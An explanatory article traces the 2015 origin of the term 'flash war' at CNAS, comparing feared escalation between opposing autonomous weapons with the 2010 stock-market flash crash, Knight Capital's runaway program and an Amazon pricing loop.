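# The Origin of "Flash War" in Risk Analyses of Autonomous Weapons

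## What "flash war" means and the terms the argument uses

A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates because automated weapons on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can step in. Risk analysts use the term for a hypothetical conflict, and no known war has begun this way. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, spread the term from 2015 onwards. They modelled it on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another.

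Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea, and each patrols it with armed drones. Each side expects the other to jam its radio links, so each has programmed its drones to return fire without human approval. One night a drone misreads a reflection off the water as a missile launch and shoots at one of the other side's drones, which shoots back. Nearby drones detect an attack on their own side and join in, and one of them hits a ship. All this takes less than a minute. By the time the duty officers open the first alert, both sides have lost aircraft, one has lost sailors, and neither knows who began it. The first shot was a mistake, but the drones that fired afterward were working as programmed.

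Paul Scharre, the CNAS researcher most closely associated with the phrase, has also described the idea more loosely. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he spoke of interactions so fast "that they escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control". That description could include cases in which people can still intervene, but late or badly.

### Who chooses the target

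People use the word "autonomous" to describe at least three different things: how much control a person keeps over a machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) treats these as independent of one another. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that work unsupervised, but a fault in the mine can kill someone. Similarly, a weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated, as long as it chooses what to attack.

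A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has approved. This is often described as having a human "in the loop", where the loop is roughly the strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American HARM missile, for example, homes in on enemy radars without further input from the crew after launch. But the crew must fire it at a known or likely radar for it to be useful, and it flies for only about four and a half minutes with a narrow field of view. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) classified it as semi-autonomous because a person picked the radar and the missile has little chance of finding another.

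The boundary depends partly on how people use the weapon. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* classifies such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the chosen target. The label would fit much less well if a crew fired the same missile carelessly into an area full of radars.

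A supervised autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). The Aegis combat system on US Navy ships can work this way, and Scharre (2023) used it as his example in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defences with supervised modes by early 2015. These defences protect bases and vehicles from rockets and missiles that arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

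An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. The standard existing example is the Israeli Harpy, a small flying bomb that can circle for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area for radars and dive into one it finds. The people who launch it need to know roughly where the enemy's radars are, but not which one it will hit, and they may be unable to call it back.

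These classes overlap. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes supervised weapons, because they also choose their own targets, and writers often use "fully autonomous" or "out of the loop" for weapons that nobody can stop in time. Scharre pointed out in 2016 that a system with a human on the loop can still do great damage if it acts much faster than its operator can react. A flash war could therefore occur even between two supervised systems, if the exchange ended before either supervisor understood it.

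Writers also disagree about which weapons count as fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) said that such weapons did not yet exist, whereas Scharre put the Harpy, already in service, in that class. Scharre and Horowitz complained in 2015 that there was no internationally agreed definition, though the Pentagon, the Red Cross and a UN investigator all used similar ones. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as disputed as ever.

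### One weapon, one arsenal, two sides

Warnings about autonomous weapons often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a single weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets. In the example above, the drone that misread the reflection might go on to fire at fishing boats, or at its own side's ships, until it had no missiles left. Mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, called fratricide, also happen when people control the weapons. But according to this claim, an autonomous weapon can repeat its error because nobody intervenes between one attack and the next. The harm is still limited by how much the weapon carries, how far it can travel and how soon somebody can stop it.

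Another claim is that a shared flaw may make many of one side's weapons fail together. Copies of a drone run the same software, so a bug in one is probably in all of them, and a hacker who can get into one may be able to get into the whole fleet. Scharre contrasted this with human error. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same mistake. If the flaw leads the weapons to attack friendly forces, the result is what Scharre called mass fratricide.

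The remaining claim is that weapons belonging to opposing sides may react to each other and escalate, with each move prompting the next. Only this kind of escalation is a flash war. Fratricide, however widespread, does not qualify, because it can happen with no enemy machines nearby. The natural measure for flash war is crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to strike first or is likely to start a war by mistake.

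The claims are easy to confuse. In a single sentence, the summary of Scharre's 2016 report lists fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation as possible results of a failing autonomous weapon. The sentence in its conclusion that contains the words "flash war" gives two possible causes, unexpected interactions between autonomous systems and hacking. Hacking alone could produce any of the three outcomes. A single wrong shot may well set off an exchange between two sides, as it did in the invented case.

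Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. A record of air defences shooting down friendly aircraft would help show how often weapons pick wrong targets. It would be very little help in predicting whether two hostile systems would escalate against each other, because that depends on the rules programmed into both. The remedies differ too. A military can test its own weapons, limit their ammunition or add a way to switch them off without another country's agreement, but it cannot test them against an opponent's secret software. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), the text of a talk by Scharre, argues that countries are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, so they would need common "rules of the road" instead.

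One case falls between the claims. Scharre thought it plausible that a state would send armed autonomous drones to patrol a tense area before any fighting had begun, because such drones put no pilot at risk and could react quickly or defend themselves when jammed. One of these drones might fire on a genuine enemy target when its commanders wanted no shooting. If the other side's leaders then argued for a day and chose to retaliate, the result would be an accidental war, but not a flash war, since people had time to decide and only one side's machine had acted. Many of strategists' worries about autonomy may turn out to be about this slower kind of war.

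Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) noted in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for diplomats, that automated missile defences could make a crisis safer, because an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting to launch. A weapon's effect on a crisis depends on what it does and where its owners deploy it, not just on whether it is autonomous.

### The debate in early 2015

By the time the phrase came into use, the debate over autonomous weapons already had official rules, a diplomatic forum and an organised campaign. The rules came first, when the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Several of the definitions above come from its glossary. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. Two days before it was issued, the organisation had published its own report on these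 weapons with Harvard's human rights clinic.

The directive let the armed forces use semi-autonomous weapons under the ordinary procedures. It also allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they did not select people as targets, and autonomous systems to use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. Anything beyond that was not banned, but it needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the weapon entered service. All systems had to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many readers, including some senior officers, have taken this to mean that a human must always be in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion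 Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel making this claim in 2021 and states that the colonel was wrong.

The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". The term covers any use of force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. It describes a weapon or fleet that attacks the wrong targets better than it describes a flash war. A drone that returns fire at an aircraft hits the kind of target its programmers had in mind, even if nobody intended the whole sequence of events. The directive comes closest to addressing that problem in its testing rules, which require the armed forces to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex operational environments. It does not cover cyber weapons,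 although Scharre named cyberspace in 2015 as a place where the advantage of speed might draw militaries towards autonomy.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original 2012 directive and kept the aim of preventing unintended engagements, but one change affects how quickly people can interrupt a machine. The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons without special approval only where people were present, so that somebody could walk over and shut down a faulty one. Scharre noted in his commentary on the new text that it dropped this condition, so the armed forces may now place such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel without senior review.

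The diplomatic forum was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 2014 they held what *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) called the first multilateral discussions of autonomous weapons. They held a second round in April 2015. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules.

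Law and ethics dominated the early meetings: whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, who would answer for an unlawful killing, and whether death by algorithm offends human dignity. Scharre and colleagues told delegates that the talks had dealt largely with how autonomous weapons would change the conduct of war and had given too little attention to whether they might start one. They were arguing for their own subject, and they asked for a working group on it, but the distinction is real. It is clearest where there are no civilians. A robot submarine that hunts other submarines in the open ocean raises few humanitarian concerns, but it could be among the most troubling weapons for crisis stability.

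The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was pressing for a ban. Scharre and Horowitz reported that 54 non-governmental organisations supported the campaign by February 2015, but criticised it for not saying clearly what it wanted to prohibit.

CNAS was somewhat separate from the campaigners. Its Ethical Autonomy Project, with money from the MacArthur Foundation, aimed to help "states, activists, academics and militaries" think through the legal, moral and strategic questions. The project covered strategic stability as well as ethics from the start. Between February and April 2015, it published an introduction to autonomy in weapons, a paper on "meaningful human control" and the primer for UN delegates. It also produced the 2016 report on operational risk. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the three 2015 papers.

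Scharre ran the center's programme on future warfare and wrote the 2016 report alone. He had served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before he worked at the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. That background partly explains the report's vocabulary. The report repeats the directive's definition of an unintended engagement word for word and, like the directive, measures risk by the probability and consequences of failure. Those terms describe what can go wrong with a military's own weapons. Scharre and his colleagues looked to the stock market to describe what might happen between two militaries.

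## The 2010 stock-market crash and other automated trading failures

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by roughly 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within half an hour. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, the index had never fallen so far in a day. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow was down about 3.9 per cent at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes.

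### The crash minute by minute

The SEC regulates the share market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. On 30 September 2010, their staffs released a joint report that remains the standard account of the 6 May crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects it with related documents.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. E-minis are electronically traded contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The regulators did not name the group, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said many reports had identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

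The group set a program to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of price or time. Tying a sale to volume usually keeps it from swamping the market, since heavy trading tends to mean there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when a few traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, spreading the fall to the stock market. After about ten minutes, the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

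All of this trading counted as volume, so the sell program sped up. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary published the day after the joint report, describes a loop in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume brought faster selling. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The same group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, when it also took price and time into account.

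By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy the E-mini on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard in the exchange's software stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a cascade of waiting orders would otherwise move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price.

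Buyers returned and the E-mini recovered. The sell program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising.

Many individual shares kept falling for longer. Private investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and the crash triggered these orders when almost nobody was bidding. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

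### The dispute over causes

Many people read the joint report as blaming the mutual fund group, but CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in the statement *Crash Cart*, took it to mean that "there was no one culprit". The size of the sale supports either reading. The 75,000 contracts were the largest one-day change in any trader's position since the start of the year, but only about 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May.

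The most detailed study of the fast traders is Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2017). They used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded extremely often and held few contracts. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Kyle concluded in a set of slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that these holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

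Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. They measured how the traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three days before the crash, and compared this with the period on 6 May when the price was falling. The relationship hardly changed for the fast traders, but it did change for the slower market makers, who also bought and sold all day, though far less often.

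This shows that the fast traders did not panic, but their normal behaviour may still have made the fall worse. They usually traded just ahead of price moves. On the three days before the crash, they did 34 per cent of the buying from sellers' standing orders at the best price, but 58 per cent of it just before that price rose. On 6 May they bought at first, which slowed the fall, and then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. The data left out unfilled orders, so the study could not detect traders cancelling their bids, which is one of the main ways buyers withdraw. The study is also not a fully independent check on the joint report, which had drawn on an early version of it.

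*Rock around the Clock* (2014), a simulation study, gives fast traders a larger role. It modelled a market of slow and fast traders and defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Such crashes arose from the trading itself, and they disappeared when the model contained only slow traders. The result depends on the rules that the modellers gave the fast traders. It makes the claim that fast traders can produce flash crashes more plausible, but does little to show how much they contributed to the 2010 crash.

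On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, whom the 2010 joint report had not mentioned. He traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His software placed four to six very large sell orders and kept moving them to keep them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. The CFTC alleged that he ran this program for more than two hours immediately before the plunge, and that the pressure from almost $200 million of such orders contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

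Sarao faced 22 criminal counts. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In a parallel civil settlement, Mondaq reported, he admitted spoofing on the day of the crash. The settlement banned him from trading and required him to pay a $25.74 million penalty and hand over another $12.87 million. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them build other cases.

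Navinder Sarao's guilty plea did not settle how much of the crash he caused. The CFTC alleged that he used his spoofing program on more than 400 trading days, and the E-mini did not collapse like this on the others, which suggests that his spoofing was not enough by itself to cause the crash.

The evidence fits a crash that fast trading programs amplified but did not start. People had ordered the large sale, and the market was short of buyers before the sale began. The 6 May crash is therefore a weaker precedent for flash war than it would be if the popular account were true and rival algorithms had brought down a healthy market by themselves.

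### Knight Capital: one firm's runaway program

The failure of Knight Capital, a large American share dealer, had a much simpler cause. On 1 August 2012 the firm began using new software to send customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody had checked, as Feldman recounts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That server still held old code that split each customer's order into many smaller ones. The old code had once counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting function and never retested the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

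The SEC found that 212 small customer orders caused Knight's system to send millions of orders within 45 minutes. Those orders led to over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 companies and funds. By the time Knight stopped the system, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Undoing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, and it merged with a rival the following year.

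*Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that Knight's staff ignored dozens of error messages before the trading began. The people supervising the system could intervene at any time, but they did not understand what had gone wrong. They tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers on which it was working properly, which made the problem worse for a while because those servers started to run the old code as well.

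The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which it had introduced in 2010 to prevent this sort of accident. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* included among its lessons for other dealers the need for controls that can halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Other firms' programs traded with Knight that morning, but they did not cause or sustain the error. The faulty server would have kept sending orders however those programs responded, as long as somebody filled them. Knight's failure therefore resembles a weapon, or a fleet of weapons with a shared flaw, that keeps attacking the wrong targets. It offers little support for the claim that two sides' machines may drive each other into a war.

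### The Amazon price loop

A 2011 price spiral on Amazon is a much better example of two programs driving each other's behavior. A researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist, wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies for sale at more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the prices climb for over a week and working out the rules that set them.

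Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to make its copy the cheapest by a small margin. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer placed an order, so it would have needed a higher price to cover the cost. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its price fixed.

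If bordeebook's price starts at $100, profnath sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook then raises its own to $126.84. Each round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. The price reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty, and $1.35 million after forty. After 52 rounds it is about $23.4 million, close to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. At one round a day, this would take less than two months.

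More generally, if one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's and the rival then sets its own at *b* times the result, the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times (*ab*)ⁿ. Unless something outside the loop intervenes, the price grows without limit when *ab* is greater than 1 and falls towards zero when it is less than 1. With profnath undercutting by 0.17 per cent, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would eventually have produced a million-dollar book.

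Somebody eventually intervened. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The mistake probably cost the sellers nothing, since nobody was likely to buy at the inflated prices. Even so, two experienced sellers took surprisingly long to notice a loop that changed prices only once a day.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the feedback on 6 May 2010. If each contract the sell program sold led to *k* trades in the following minute, as fast traders passed it around, the program would respond by selling another 0.09*k* contracts. Its selling could grow without limit only if *k* was above about 11. If *k* was 5, the feedback would raise its rate of selling by about 80 per cent before levelling off, which could still do a lot of damage.

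In most markets the strength of each reaction also varies from one moment to the next, so researchers work with averages. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimated the branching ratio of E-mini price changes from 1998 to 2010 and examined the day of the crash more closely. The ratio is the average number of further price changes that each change directly triggers. As long as it stays below 1, every burst of activity eventually dies out, although a burst may still be large if the ratio is close to 1.

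### Circuit breakers and how well they work

The five-second pause in Chicago came from a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too fast. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers for the whole share market after the crash of October 1987, but in 2010 the lowest trigger was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which the index did not quite reach on 6 May. The Chicago pause covered only E-minis, and many shares on other exchanges kept falling after it ended.

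When Schapiro spoke to the Senate two weeks later, the SEC was already working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. The SEC also banned the placeholder bids, some as low as one cent, that had produced the most absurd prices of the crash.

A more elaborate system, "limit up-limit down", replaced the first pauses in 2013. It blocks trades outside a band around a share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges also lowered the triggers for market-wide halts. For most of the day, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 now halts all share trading for 15 minutes,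 as does a 13 per cent fall. A 20 per cent fall closes the market until the next day.

The first serious test came on 24 August 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 did not reach the 7 per cent trigger, so the market as a whole stayed open, but SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 individual shares and funds.

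Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single one. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares in the baskets were paused or had not yet opened, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped bidding. Some funds fell by more than a third, although the shares in them had fallen far less. When the funds began to rebound, the bands blocked the rise and caused further pauses. The circuit breakers were designed for one share at a time and worked badly when hundreds of linked prices moved together. The exchanges later changed the reopening auctions so the permitted range widens until buy and sell orders match.

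A circuit breaker with a badly chosen trigger may even speed up a fall. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused its share markets after a 5 per cent drop and closed them for the day after 7 per cent. It closed the markets on its first day and again three days later, the second time about half an hour after they opened. The regulator then abandoned it. Many analysts blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so help cause it.

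The American system did better in March 2020, when the spread of covid-19 set off the 7 per cent trigger on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm, though some of its members helped to run the system they were assessing. Prices often kept falling after the halts, and on 16 March the S&P 500 closed 12 per cent down. But investors had good reasons to sell that month, which no pause could have removed. A pause is more useful when prices are falling mainly because of the trading itself, as they were at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010.

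The Chicago exchange still uses very short pauses. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a version that also suspends trading in the related options until a few seconds after the futures resume. This makes it less likely that a linked market will trade on stale prices while the other is paused. The exchange can do this because both markets run on its own computers. Scharre uses "circuit breaker" for a person who can interrupt a weapon's attacks, but such a person would normally have authority over only one side's weapons.

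## The first uses of "flash war" in 2015

The phrase "flash war" appears in three texts from April and May 2015, all by people working at or with CNAS. These texts predate Scharre's 2016 report and his 2018 book, the sources people usually cite for the phrase. The idea behind it is older still and began outside CNAS.

The earliest known use is in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an article by Alexander Velez-Green (2015) for the American defence news site Defense One. Velez-Green was then a research intern in the 20YY Warfare Initiative, the CNAS programme that Scharre directed. CNAS's records give two dates for the article. The bibliography of CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project* gives 12 April 2015, the day before the UN talks opened in Geneva, while a notice on CNAS's website gives 14 April. The earlier date is probably right, because an Indian blog reposted the article's opening under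 12 April and the website's notices seem to be dated late. The notice for another Defense One article from that week, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), is also dated later than the bibliography entry, by one day.

Scharre used the phrase in Geneva on 13 April, and he and Horowitz used it again in the New York Times on 26 May.

### Two cyber defences that hack back

Velez-Green built his article around the Amazon price loop, a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and the 2010 flash crash. He credited one Soviet officer's common sense with preventing a nuclear war, but the trading programs of 2010 had moved too fast for human judgment to help. He argued that if autonomous weapons took decisions about escalation away from people, a single engagement could spiral out of control into a "flash war", especially where several such weapons formed a feedback loop.

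His main example is set in cyberspace. Governments and companies were investing in "active cyber defences", which can include hacking back, which means tracing an intrusion to its origin and attacking the computers there. Velez-Green acknowledged that hacking back was not US policy and would be extremely difficult. But it was technically feasible, and he thought the speed of cyber conflict would force both sides to automate most of their attack and defence.

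In his scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems without human approval. A's defences respond in kind, which triggers another attack from B's. The retaliation could then spread to new networks if the volume of attacks crossed a "redline" in one side's software. It could also spread if the networks involved went down and others came online to retaliate in their place.

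The escalation depends largely on the redlines. As with the Amazon prices, the attacks grow only if the product of the two sides' multipliers is above 1. If both defences answer every attack with one of equal size, the product is exactly 1, and the attacks might continue indefinitely without growing. They would shrink if each one destroyed part of the other side's ability to reply. For a stolen file to lead to what Velez-Green called "full-blown cyber war", at least one state would probably need to have programmed its defences to respond with larger attacks than they received, with no upper limit. He gave no evidence that any state had done this.

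He also argued that people might be unable to end the exchange even if they noticed it early. B's operators could switch off their counterattacks, but that would leave B exposed if A carried on. A's operators would face the same problem. Without trust, or some way of enforcing a joint halt, neither side would risk stopping first.

Velez-Green called this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Whether the label fits depends on what the two countries want. Suppose a joint halt is worth 3 to each country, continued fighting is worth 1, and stopping alone is worth 0. If attacking a country that has stopped is worth 4, each country does better by continuing to attack, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth only 2, because neither government wanted the fight, each would stop if it were confident that the other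 would too. This is called an assurance game, and it is easier to solve. The two governments would need a hotline and a way to show that their attacks had stopped, but not a referee to punish cheating.

Either way, the scenario has a fast stage, in which machines start the exchange, and a slower one, in which people understand what is happening but still find it hard to stop. The slower stage is an old problem between hostile states, and automation adds a new way for it to arise.

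Velez-Green did not oppose autonomous weapons. Six weeks earlier, in *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), he had argued that a robot guard on the border with North Korea could make war less likely. In April he wanted militaries to consider how a weapon might malfunction, and whether friendly, neutral or hostile autonomous weapons would be operating near it. He also recommended weighing the value of keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". He admitted that people make terrible mistakes too, citing the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But he thought a person in the loop had at least a chance of keeping one tragedy from growing into a catastrophe.

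The dilemma he describes limits this remedy, because a person who breaks the circuit after the shooting has started may leave one side open to attack. The circuit breaker is therefore most useful before the first retaliation.

### Secret algorithms and "rules of the road"

Scharre's remarks to the CCW, which CNAS published, were mostly about definitions and motives. He gave three reasons a state might want autonomous weapons: speed, the loss of radio contact with uncrewed vehicles, and fear that its rivals were building them. He thought even poor radio contact could keep a person in control, because someone could approve unexpected targets over a link about as fast as a 1990s dial-up modem. But such a link does not make decisions faster, and speed makes a flash war possible.

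He also asked delegates to separate legal questions from strategic ones, because some things are "legal and moral, but unwise". Flash war is a good example, since two autonomous weapons could obey the law of war and still start a war that neither government wanted.

Scharre argued that because states keep their algorithms secret, two autonomous systems may first interact in a crisis, without anyone having tested them together. Hacking, false data, human error or a malfunction could make the outcome worse. He used the phrase near the end, concluding that countries should discuss "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons, since "a 'flash war' would benefit no one".

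That last remark is also why an agreement might be possible. Governments compete over most weapons, but they would share an interest in avoiding a flash war.

Scharre did not tell the delegates what the rules should be, but the comparison with traffic suggests rules about outward behaviour. Drivers can share a road without knowing one another's plans because everyone keeps to the same side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for their warships and military aircraft in 1972. States could also agree that armed drones should keep a certain distance from each other or give a warning before firing, and each side could watch whether the other complied. Promises about how a drone will respond when shot at would do the most to prevent a flash war, but they are much harder to check because the response is hidden in the software until the drone comes under fire.

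### A danger that better sensors would not remove

Horowitz and Scharre brought the phrase to a much larger audience in *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015), a New York Times opinion piece. The piece partly answered advocates of a ban, who often said that machines could not comply with the law of war because they could not reliably distinguish civilians from military targets.

The two men replied that this was true in some situations and less clear in others. They added that the technology could improve, and that future sensors might be better than humans at telling a person holding a rake from a person holding a rifle. They noted that a bomb dropped in the Second World War had a 50 per cent chance of landing within half a mile of its target, whereas by 2015 bombs were accurate to within five feet. They wrote that governments should not ban autonomous weapons "based on the state of the technology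 today", but should start work immediately on keeping human judgement and accountability in the use of force.

"Flash war" appears a little later, among the problems that would remain even if the weapons recognised their targets accurately. An autonomous system always follows its programming, so it is reliable in familiar conditions but prone to fail in unfamiliar ones, which are likely to include an encounter with a rival's secret software.

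This limits what better sensors can do. In the hypothetical clash between two drone patrols, a better sensor might have prevented the first shot, but not the shots fired in response.

The point also leaves a gap in Horowitz and Scharre's case against a ban. They answered the argument that the weapons are too inaccurate to be lawful, but did not discuss the argument for a ban based on the danger of flash war, which does not depend on inaccuracy. They wanted weapons to have "enough autonomy to complete the approved mission" and no more. This rule restrains each side's weapons separately but does not address what happens when those weapons meet.

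The May New York Times piece gave flash war only two sentences, and far more space to the worry that people would stop feeling responsible for killing. But it described the 2010 crash more carefully than Velez-Green and Scharre had in April, when both said that interacting trading programs caused it. The piece said only that high-frequency trading had "exacerbated" the crash, which fits the evidence better.

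### Earlier warnings without the phrase

Others had already warned that opposing machines might start a war. Many of them belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics formed in 2009 to press for limits on military robots.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund and later the group's vice-chairman, had worked out the idea in the most detail. By 2013 he was warning in print about a crisis in which two fleets of armed uncrewed vehicles met at short range. Whichever fleet attacked first could destroy much of the other, so each side would be ready to shoot at any sign of an attack, even a false one. Feedback between the two sides' warning and attack systems could then start a war, particularly if the systems were autonomous.

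Altmann's version explains why anyone would program a weapon to fire so readily, which the CNAS texts of 2015 leave rather vague. If the side that waits may lose its fleet, a hair trigger is a sensible precaution for each side, even though it endangers both. This is a problem of crisis stability in the strict sense because each side has a reason to strike first, whereas the cyber defences Velez-Green describes only retaliate.

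Altmann also compared the danger to the 2010 crash, in an interview with The Local, an English-language news site, apparently in early April 2015. He described two fleets circling one another, controlled by software that nobody had tested together, and suggested that one system might mistake the sun's reflection for a rocket launch. He was about to travel to Geneva for the same UN talks at which Scharre spoke. Altmann and CNAS may well have arrived at the comparison separately, since the crash had been famous for five years.

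Other members of ICRAC had made similar points. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of the group, told The Daily Beast in 2013 that autonomous systems competing with each other "can escalate quickly and unpredictably". *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an ICRAC member's personal essay from about 2012, warned that the "unanticipated interactions" of opposing systems could set off violence. It argued that keeping such a confrontation stable would be a difficult engineering problem, and that the engineers would be in different countries, working against each other. Scharre's argument about secret algorithms is very similar.

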